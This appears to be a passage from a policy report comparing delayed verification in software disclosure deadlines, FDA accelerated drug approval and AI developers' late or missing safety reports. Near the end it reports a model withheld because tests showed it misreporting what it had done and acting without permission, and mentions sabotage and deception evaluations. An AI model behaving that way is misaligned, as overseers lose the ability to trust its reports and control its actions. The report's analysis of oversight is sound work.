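The team has changed the rule several times. In 2020 it began to wait the full 90 days by default, even if the company had fixed the flaw sooner (ITPro, *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*). In 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the patch (ITPro, *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*). Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a company released a patch on day 47, the team would publish the details on day 77, and if it released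 one on day 83, the team would publish on day 113. A company that was nearly ready could ask for up to 14 more days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the company had 7 days, with a possible extension of 3.

On 13 November 2026 the team dropped most of these provisions. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, regardless of whether or when the company had patched it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Compared with the old rule, a company that patches on day 47 now gets 13 more days of secrecy, and one that patches on day 83 gets 23 fewer. From February, both would get less than under the old rule.

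AI is the main reason for the change. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days no longer protect users who haven't installed it. Other people are also more likely to discover the same flaw while the company is fixing it. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has little time to negotiate over each one.

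The new rule applies regardless of a flaw's severity, because less serious flaws are no harder for attackers to find. It also applies whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Silvanovich explains that the team often had to exchange several messages with a company to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, especially when the code ran only on the company's servers. The team will still track and report on repairs, but a company can no longer gain time by arguing that it has finished them.

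If a company misses the deadline, publication leaves users more exposed to attack. Silvanovich accepts that secrecy has some value in the short term, which is one reason the period is shrinking in stages. The team has also made rare exceptions, notably for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design, and says it will continue to do so.

Project Zero has shown that part of a register can be public before the repairs are complete. Since July 2025 it has announced each report within about a week (Willis, 2025). The entry names the company and product and gives the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis wanted to help companies that build on other companies' parts. A chip maker may finish a repair, and could close its entry, months before the phone makers that use the chip pass the repair on to phone owners, who remain at risk until then.

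### How quickly organisations repair flaws

The best-known flaws often stay open for a long time. CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cited Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to do so rose to 43 days.

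The 43-day median probably covers only the flaws that organisations repaired. If 74% were still at least partly open, the median for all of the flaws would have to be longer. The figure understates the delay, as in the earlier example of the manager who averaged only closed items. Even so, 43 days is about three times the two weeks that directive 22-01 normally allowed.

These figures do not show how well the directive worked, because it bound only federal agencies and Verizon's data covers organisations more generally. The fall from 38% to 26% also does not prove that security staff worked more slowly, since they may have had more to repair.

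Project Zero's reports suggest how fast that workload can grow. Suppose a company that once received three reports a year now receives three a week, or 156 a year. If each repair takes 90 days, Little's law gives an average of about 38 open flaws, up from less than one. Cutting the repair time to 30 days would lower the average to 13, still many times the earlier average, and staff would still have to complete 156 repairs a year instead of three.

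CISA responded by making most repairs less urgent. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. One agency is a small sample, and the share of urgent flaws will vary with how many systems an agency exposes to the internet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

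### Checking that a repair is real

Information security has an advantage over the other fields because many flaws have a public identifier. Two organisations can therefore tell when they have found the same flaw. CISA publishes its answers to three of the four questions in its directive for every identifier, so each agency has to work out only whether its own system is exposed. This makes it less likely that people will dispute definitions, as they did with the shuttle's waivers, which made those waivers hard to count.

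Staff can also test many repairs by scanning the system again. The scanner reports any old software that remains, even if the register lists the repair as complete, so the next scan would probably reveal a clerical error like the one before Challenger's launch. Findings about an AI model's behaviour rarely have a shared identifier or such a simple test for closure. Outside researchers provide another check, because they can find flaws that the company has overlooked or mistakenly closed.

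A scan is less useful when a company has dealt with a flaw without removing it. FedRAMP separates mitigation, which reduces the risk, from remediation, which eliminates the flaw. A fully mitigated flaw could become dangerous again if someone removed the protection, so providers should still eliminate a catalogued flaw by CISA's deadline, even after fully mitigating it. This keeps a compensating measure from becoming permanent.

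### Missing systems, low ratings and accepted flaws

Scanners and deadlines work only for systems that the security staff know about. In March 2017, staff at the credit bureau Equifax gave colleagues 48 hours to repair a critical flaw in a tool for building websites. The Government Accountability Office later found that the order had gone to an outdated mailing list and never reached the people responsible for the affected website. A scan a week after the order also missed the flaw. Attackers got in through that website in May and stole data on more than 145 million people.

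CISA's new directive tries to prevent such gaps by requiring agencies to continuously identify and tag every system that outsiders can reach, and to update their lists of internet addresses each quarter. Those duties matter as much as the three-day limit because an unlisted system has no deadline.

Underrating a flaw can have much the same effect as leaving it off the record. Under FedRAMP's rules, a class D provider that judges an N5 flaw unlikely to be exploitable has 8 days to act on it instead of 12 hours. The provider makes that judgement itself and has a commercial interest in the result. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against a provider's certification, but it may discover them only after an attack. Providers must also assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence to the contrary, and their reports must include a flaw's past and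 current ratings, so a reader can notice a downgrade made shortly before a deadline.

Once a provider labels a flaw "accepted", it must explain why, but its report no longer has to include the past ratings, a target date for the next improvement or whether the flaw is overdue. FedRAMP also advises agencies that they generally need to review an accepted flaw only when it joins the list or when they update their own risk assessment. The shuttle's waivers went ten years without review under a similar arrangement. A date for renewing the acceptance could easily be added to the existing report. FedRAMP already asks providers to consider how a new flaw interacts with older ones that they have only partly mitigated.

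### The case against fixed deadlines

A rushed patch can itself cause damage. In January 2018, Intel told customers to stop installing its first fix for Spectre because it was making some computers restart unexpectedly. An agency would normally test a patch on a few machines before installing it everywhere, but CISA counts its deadlines in calendar days, so a three-day deadline starting on a Friday would include the weekend. A longer deadline doesn't guarantee a sound patch, though, since Intel had known about Spectre for about seven months.

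CISA's guidance does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch, according to the law firm Wiley in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. An agency may still comply by disabling the equipment or taking it off the internet, as Satter reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (2026). This is sensible for a little-used server, but doing it to a system that pays benefits would cause the kind of outage the agency is trying to avoid.

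Companies that receive Project Zero's reports raised two other objections. A strict deadline for one group of flaws may lead staff to repair those first, even when other people have reported worse ones. And a company that cannot meet the deadline may stop trying. Project Zero responded to the second objection by giving companies more than a year to move from a 90-day deadline to a 30-day one. CISA gave agencies six months to prepare for a three-day deadline, although it applied that deadline only to the most dangerous flaws.

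Repair deadlines can start too late, because CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue after attackers have used it, and a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The directive therefore requires an investigation when attackers have exploited a flaw that gives total control of a system, and either the system is exposed or the attack can be automated. Inside Privacy describes CISA's recommended schedule, in which staff define the scope within two hours, collect evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, and report their findings within 72 hours. Staff have to collect the evidence before patching, because restarting a computer to install a patch can erase traces of an intruder from its memory.

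## Drugs approved before the confirming trial is finished

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed some drugs onto the market before trials have confirmed their benefit, under a programme called accelerated approval. Checking that a cancer drug lengthens lives may take hundreds of patients and several years, whereas a security team can often check a repair by scanning the system again. Accelerated approval is the nearest precedent for releasing a product before its maker has completed an important test. The company must promise to complete the test to sell the drug, and the FDA can end sales if the result is bad.

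### What the FDA accepts in advance

The FDA's accelerated approval programme began as a response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when patients could not wait for long trials. It is for serious conditions with few good treatments. For a regular approval, a company normally has to show that its drug improves how patients feel or function, or how long they live. For an accelerated approval, it can rely on a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. In cancer, this is usually whether tumours shrink.

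A surrogate can mislead even if it is closely correlated with survival. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the outcome itself. Patients whose tumours shrink may generally live longer, but a drug that shrinks tumours for a few months and has severe side effects may not help them.

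The company must run a confirmatory trial, on a timetable agreed with the FDA, to verify the benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval but does not have to. The deadline for this deferral is weakly enforced. Unlike an airliner, which may not fly once its repair is overdue, a drug with an overdue trial stays on sale until the company gives up the approval or the FDA completes a withdrawal.

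### Why the trial becomes less urgent

A company loses a month of sales for every month its drug's approval is delayed. Once the drug is approved, the company already has those sales, and the confirming trial costs money and could end them. NPR's *5 things to know about the FDA's flawed approach* (2022) cites an analysis by the price-comparison company GoodRx, which found that drugs with accelerated approval had 26% more price increases over ten years than other medicines. This shows that the waiting period can be lucrative, but not that companies prolong it on purpose. A company also has a reason to finish the trial, since regular approval removes the threat of withdrawal.

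Medical Economics reports that government inspectors identified two other causes of delay: advances in the standard treatment and changes in who owns the drug. A better standard treatment can make a trial's comparison group out of date before the trial ends.

Trials of weaker drugs take longer. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied cancer drugs that eventually won regular approval. Those whose benefit was initially rated low took a median of 3.8 years, compared with 2.4 years for the rest. Companies may move faster on drugs they believe in. Small effects are also harder to detect, and as a rule of thumb, a trial needs four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. Either way, a late trial is some evidence against the drug.

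### How many trials are late, and how they end

The best-known count of unfinished confirmatory trials is in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). The FDA's drug centre had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and 104 of them still had incomplete trials. In 35 of those cases, at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, including one that was nearly twelve years late. Public insurance programmes had spent over $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

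The figure of 35 in 104 probably understates how often trials run late, because many of the other trials were not yet due. In June 2022, 73 of the 108 products awaiting confirmation had been approved less than three years earlier, according to FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). A later study, covered by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that half of confirmatory studies were late.

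Most cancer drugs approved early do eventually get a final decision. Tibau's team counted 166 cancer uses that the FDA approved early between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had regular approval, 30 had been taken off the label and 34 were undecided. The median wait was 3.1 years for a conversion and 3.8 years for a withdrawal, but these figures leave out the undecided cases. Friends of Cancer Research's later *30 years of accelerated approval* found 110 of 344 approvals undecided. Of those, 79% were less than five years old, so most seem to be undecided because they are recent, not because they have been forgotten.

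The FDA can convert an accelerated approval to a regular one without proof that patients live longer. Only 34 of the 102 converted cancer uses had shown a survival gain in their confirmatory trials. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on surrogate measures again at the confirmation stage. A drug can also help patients without extending their lives, for instance by easing symptoms. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reports that fewer than half of recent cancer drugs on the programme had shown a clinical benefit, in either survival or quality of life, after five years.

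### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011 because, in one trial, fewer women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. That trial was not designed to establish whether the babies were healthier, but the confirmatory trial of 1,708 women was. In the confirmatory trial, death or serious illness affected 5.4% of newborns in the Makena group and 5.2% in the placebo group, and the drug did not delay births either.

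*Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) gives the dates up to the failed trial, and *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) gives most of the later ones. Together they show which stages took up the time.

| Stage | End of stage | Time taken | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the trial after approval | October 2018 | 7 years 8 months | US recruitment slowed, so the trial expanded abroad |
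| Announcing the result | March 2019 | 5 months | The company reported that the drug had failed |
| Proposing withdrawal | October 2020 | 19 months | Outside advisers split 9–7 in favour of withdrawal |
| Granting a hearing | August 2021 | 10 months | The company asked for a hearing and submitted its data |
| Holding the hearing | October 2022 | 14 months | The two sides disputed documents and procedure |
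| Final decision | April 2023 | 6 months | The FDA received a report on the hearing and reached its decision |

About two thirds of the twelve years went on getting the result and one third on acting on it.

The trial had begun in November 2009, more than a year before approval, so a late start does not explain the first part. Once Makena was on sale, a pregnant American could get it from her doctor, whereas in the trial she might receive a placebo. The company turned to Russia and Ukraine to find enough women, and the deadlines for its two required studies moved back by two years. Meanwhile the drug passed through several owners, including AMAG, which bought it in 2014 for $675 million and made more than $1 billion from it before the trial failed.

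Moving the trial abroad also gave Covis, the drug's last owner, an argument against the result. About three quarters of the participants were from outside the United States, and Covis said they were at lower risk than the women the drug was meant for. But FDA staff found no benefit among the American participants either. Early approval had thus slowed the trial and made its result easier to dispute.

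After the failure, Covis wanted to keep selling Makena to women at high risk while it ran another trial. FDA staff expected that trial to take at least another decade, and thought it would be impossible to run in the United States while the drug was on sale. The patient representative on the advisory committee said that if a drug were still on the market, "I would find a way to get it." But one doctor on the committee thought withdrawal would make women doubt the drug and refuse to join a trial. The committee voted 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale.

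The company had 15 days to request a hearing and another 30 to submit its evidence, although it obtained an extension. Witten's account of the procedure mentions no comparable deadlines for the FDA. Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey* reports that Covis agreed in March 2023 to withdraw the drug but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales. The FDA refused and ended the approval immediately on 6 April. Fortune (2023) describes this as the first time the agency had formally forced such a drug off the market. The FDA had earlier revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer over its maker's objections, but Avastin remained on sale for other uses.

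### The reform of December 2022

Congress changed the programme in December 2022, too late to apply to Makena. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw approvals through a faster procedure.

In its guidance, the FDA counts a trial as under way only if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and shows progress towards it. There is good reason to expect an early start to help, because in the study by Tibau and colleagues, drugs whose trials were already running at approval took a median of 2.8 years to convert to regular approval, compared with 5.6 years for the others. Some of that gap may arise because companies start trials early for their most promising drugs. The possible improvement is also limited,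 because 79% of the converted uses already had a trial running at approval.

Makena's confirmatory trial had started before approval, so it would have met the basic condition of this requirement, although BioCentury's *Makena shows why FDA wants confirmatory trials started before accelerated approval* (2023) presents the drug as a reason for it. The trial needed to recruit more of its American patients before they could get the drug outside the trial. Pink Sheet's *AMAG's Makena* suggested that the experience might lead the FDA to wait until confirmatory trials were at an advanced stage. The faster withdrawal procedure would have been more useful to the agency in the four years after the trial failed.

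The backlog seems to have shrunk since the reform. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026, half of them less than five months late. Seven were more than a year late, and the worst was almost five years late. The inspector general found 35 overdue cases in 2022, but counted drug applications instead of requirements, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Withdrawals were also getting faster before the law could have had much effect. RAPS reports that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 between 2013 and 2023.

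The FDA can withdraw an approval quickly if the company agrees. It approved Zepzelca for a type of lung cancer in June 2020. In June 2026 the drug's maker announced that patients on it had lived a median of 8.7 months, against 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval for that use on 30 September, less than four months later (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). In four earlier cancer cases the same step had taken between one and 47 months (Healio, 2025, *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’*). Even so, patients had been taking Zepzelca for six years by the time the approval was withdrawn. Its maker did not contest the withdrawal, so the case is little evidence of how the new procedure works against a company that resists.

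The reform covers only accelerated approvals, but companies also owe studies on other drugs. The FDA approved Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that its maker run a long safety study. Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the study had enrolled 21 of 300 planned patients by autumn 2025. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure, and the FDA has since identified dozens of cases that the drug possibly or probably caused.

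Stricter rules could also shift approvals to other routes. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025, which found that a growing number were based on tumour response and on trials without a comparison group. If the FDA gives such a drug regular approval, the company avoids the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval would have required.

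### What early access is worth

Delay before approval also harms patients. The programme gave patients earlier access to the first HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years earlier than it otherwise would have. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average.

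The gains are very uneven. Naci and colleagues studied people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and estimated a gain of 76,164 years of life among about 179,000 patients. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. More than half of the patients took drugs with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for uses that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Medicare spent an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

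Automatically ending approvals when confirming trials run late would remove some good drugs along with the bad. Suppose 100 patients are taking drugs with overdue trials. Compared with the alternative, the drug adds four months of life for 60 of them and shortens life by two months for the other 40. Ending all the approvals would lose 240 months of life and save 80. With these effects, automatic expiry would help only if fewer than a third of the patients were on a drug that worked. Regulators cannot know that share before the trials end, which is a reason to judge each late trial separately and put most of the pressure on recruitment.

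This argument is much weaker once a trial has failed. Covis pointed to Iressa, a lung cancer drug that the FDA had left on the market after a failed trial. Its maker eventually withdrew it, but later trials showed that it helped patients whose tumours had a particular mutation, and the FDA approved it for them in 2015. Iressa shows that a drug can fail a trial and still help some patients, but also that a company can find that benefit and win a new approval after the drug has left the market.

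### How a drug differs from an AI model

A drug does not change after approval. Patients who took Zepzelca in 2026 received the same substance as those who took it in 2020, so even a very late result applied to the product on sale. An AI developer that publishes a system card late may already have updated or replaced the model the card describes. Most tests of an AI model do not depend on recruiting patients or waiting years to see who survives, so an AI developer has less reason than a drug company to take years to finish them.

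## AI safety tests and reports left until after release

When the FDA approves a drug early, it agrees with the company on a timetable for the trial the company still has to complete. AI developers have promised governments that they will test their most capable models and publish the results, but most of these promises set no publication date. If a developer releases a model without a safety report, outsiders often cannot tell whether it skipped the tests or has only been slow to write them up, or whether it has broken its promise.

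### What developers promised

In July 2023, Google and other leading companies agreed at the White House to publish a report on every significant new model more powerful than the best then available. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that these reports should cover tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on appropriate use, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Google made similar promises in a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Elon Musk's xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones.

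Signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They also agreed to report publicly on the model's capabilities and limitations, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in the testing, but they set no deadline for these disclosures. A company may withhold details from the public if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but it should still share them with its home government.

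A missing report can have three explanations:

- The developer did not run the test, so nobody knows the result.
- The developer ran the test but has not published the result, so outsiders cannot check it.
- The developer tested another version of the model and is relying on that result.

A late report looks like an evaluation gap until it comes out, even though the test took place. The table lists thirteen cases in which both the promise and the outcome are at least partly on record.

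| Case | Released or due | What followed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's regular tests | Every three months in 2024 | Tests finished three days late | Late test |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | Early 2025 | Card weeks later | Late report |
| xAI's safety framework | February 2025 | Full version in August 2025 | Late framework |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page card on 16 April, longer report in late June | Late report |
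| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No report | Unknown |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | Late report, but test dates unknown |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Safety report the same month | No sign of delay |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | No card for the Pro version | Test on another version |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Promised sabotage report on 10 February | Promise kept |
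| Google's Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | Card for a newer model a week later | Late report or test on another version |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | No card for the Pro version | Test on another version |
| OpenAI's risk tiers | June to September 2026 | None by 14 September | Missing rating |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Card the same day | Promise kept |

Thirteen cases from four companies are too few to show how often reports are late. Journalists and campaigners also look for missing reports, so a list like this will contain more failures than a random sample would. Anthropic's releases in the summer of 2026 each had their own card and attracted no such attention.

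### Reports that came weeks later

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, in early 2025 and published its system card weeks later. When the newsletter Transformer asked about safety testing, OpenAI provided some information. This suggests that the company had run tests but was slow to report them, although it does not show how complete the tests were.

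Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro drew more criticism because the model was arguably the most capable in the world. The company made it freely available on 25 March 2025, and the announcement did not mention safety. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that, without a card, outsiders could not know whether Google had tested the model at all. On 2 April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming". The next day, its head of product for Gemini instead said the card was missing because Google considered the release experimental. PauseAI, a campaign group, includes this explanation in a timeline in its case against the company, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

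Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google was still calling the model a preview while making it widely available to American college students. The first version of the card did not mention outside testers. Google added a reference to them on 28 April but did not name them.

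Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, thought the card was so thin that Google might not have finished its safety tests. He also suggested that Google might have finished them but be withholding the results until the model was available to all its users. Google's stated policy fits the second explanation better. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company promised one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family became generally available. Google could therefore postpone the report by keeping the model in preview.

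The longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late June, three months after the model's first release. According to a later summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the fuller documents covered tests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and for signs of deception. The model had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical level above it. Security staff at other organisations would have found these details most useful in the spring, when people were starting to use the model.

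In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, of "a troubling breach of trust". They wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested its models. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among those that had tested Gemini 2.5, according to Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. In April, Fortune had asked about the institute's role and received no answer.

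Google's denial is defensible on timing, since it had not promised a report by any particular day. Even PauseAI argued only that the company had violated the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. The group's other complaint is stronger, because Google had explicitly promised to explain whether governments had taken part in the testing and would not do so. The record does not establish that Google released the model untested.

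It is harder to tell what safety testing xAI did on Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that xAI released the model in July 2025 without a safety report and did not respond when Fortune asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, pointed to examples of Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

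Grok 4 has a model card, whose file name is dated 20 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the card contains results on knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack skills, deception and persuasion. The institute also says that xAI ran its final tests on the version it released. This does not show when the tests took place, because a company can still test a model a month after releasing it. Hendrycks's statement is the only evidence that xAI tested Grok 4 before release.

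xAI also had no finished safety framework to judge the results against. It had published an eight-page draft in February 2025, and by 13 May it had missed its own deadline for the final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported. A more complete version came out in August, after Grok 4. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, counts this as six months late and describes the draft as largely placeholders. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises.

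### Models without a report of their own

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which it released the same week with a report, did better on many benchmarks. The argument has some basis in the White House commitments, which cover only models more powerful than the existing frontier. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than its older GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, but they were within the company's standards for release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 also met those standards.

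OpenAI could have answered the question with a short comparison of GPT-4.1 and o3. If o3 was better than GPT-4.1 at every dangerous task in the tests, and OpenAI considered o3 safe to release, those tests would have given little reason to worry about GPT-4.1. A better average score on general benchmarks is weaker evidence, since a model can be worse overall and still be better at one dangerous task.

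A year later, a similar argument arose over GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.4. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the system card covered only Thinking. GPT-5.4 Pro was slow and expensive, and it scored 83.3% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) argued that OpenAI had released the state-of-the-art (SOTA) model without publishing any safety tests of it.

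They had found the gap while testing another company's model, when they mistakenly spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version. Pro did noticeably better, and when they looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare, they found no card for it either. GPT-5.2 Pro had come out on 11 December 2025, and they estimate that no other model overtook it on some biology tasks for about two months.

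Readers' comments later led to a prominent correction to the post. The readers had said that OpenAI's Pro versions had lacked separate cards since o3-pro, and that Pro was probably not a different model. According to one reader, Pro seems to run the Thinking model several times on the same question and select the best answer. If so, OpenAI did test the underlying model, and the missing test is of another version of it. The reader had the impression that OpenAI considers such additions safe if the underlying model is safe enough to withstand malicious users who build something similar themselves.

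Extra computation can still make a large difference. Suppose a model solves a difficult task on 30% of attempts. A system that makes eight independent attempts and always recognises a correct answer will solve the task about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94). Real systems gain less, because their attempts tend to fail in similar ways and they do not always choose the right answer. But a model that tests slightly below a danger threshold could exceed it with extra computation.

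OpenAI ran its biological tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 as well as the standard one. The model's card explained that GPT-5 was close to the company's threshold for biological risk and that additional computation could raise some scores. Mahajan and a co-author found no comparable results for GPT-5.4 Pro. They were willing to bet that OpenAI had not tested it as fully as GPT-5.4 Thinking, but they had no direct evidence. They also considered it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI runs its models behind its own safety filters.

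### When a test on another version is good enough

Google openly uses one model's test results to assess another. In the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google DeepMind reasons that Flash is unlikely to reach any of the company's critical capability levels because it is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which did not reach them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* applies the same argument to the company's live speech translator, and originally relied on a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro. By 26 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) had updated that card to rely on tests of both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

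This shortcut, like Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5, is reasonable when the tested model is the stronger one. It can fail if the weaker model has had special training, and Bankston warned that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity may behave very differently from the original. The shortcut does not work for GPT-5.4 Pro, because OpenAI published tests of the weaker version and released the stronger one alongside it.

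Google may have done the same with Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. On 12 February 2026 it released an update that scored 84.6% on the abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety tests, and that these supported the decision to release.

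The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, so users had a frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous one. The scores make this plausible, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% on the same test is much closer to Deep Think's result than Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% is. However, Deep Think's extra computation could also account for much of its gain over Gemini 3 Pro.

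If Gallagher is right and Google had already tested the new model, the delay in reporting was about a week, but the spokesperson's first answer was wrong. If Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Google was relying on tests of a much weaker system, supplemented by evaluations whose results it did not give. The audio card relies on Gemini 3.1 Pro together with Deep Think, so Google did eventually test that combination. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives only its month of publication, so it does not help to date the tests.

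### Promises that developers kept

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report examines how a model with harmful goals of its own might undermine the people using it, and what would prevent this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its sabotage risk report on 10 February (Anthropic, 2026).

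Anthropic's safety framework did not require this report at the time. It required one only for models above a certain threshold for automating AI research, and the company judged that Opus 4.6 was below it. But Anthropic was finding that judgement increasingly difficult and subjective, so it did not want to rely on it alone. The promise had no date, so Anthropic kept it even though it published the report five days after the release. That count follows the standard that the British lawmakers proposed to Google, which treats a model as released once the public can use it.

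Google seems to have reported faster after Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate report on the model's most serious risks, the same month. OpenAI made a more precise promise in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, saying it would describe its safety, security and alignment tests in the system card when it launched GPT-6 Astra. It kept that promise two days later, when it released the model and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the same day.

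OpenAI also kept a public log of its changes to the card and the reasons for them. On 9 September it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and removed a chart that it considered confusing. On 22 September it corrected health results from a misconfigured test, and added Astra's results on newer versions of some alignment tests. These changes came within three weeks of the release, and without the log, later readers might assume that OpenAI had known everything in the card at launch.

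The strongest argument for finishing tests before release is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but cancelled the release after internal tests showed that, compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done and more inclined to go ahead with a task without permission. Zeff (2026) reported the cancellation in September in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. If OpenAI had left those tests until November, it would have had to withdraw a model that people were already using.

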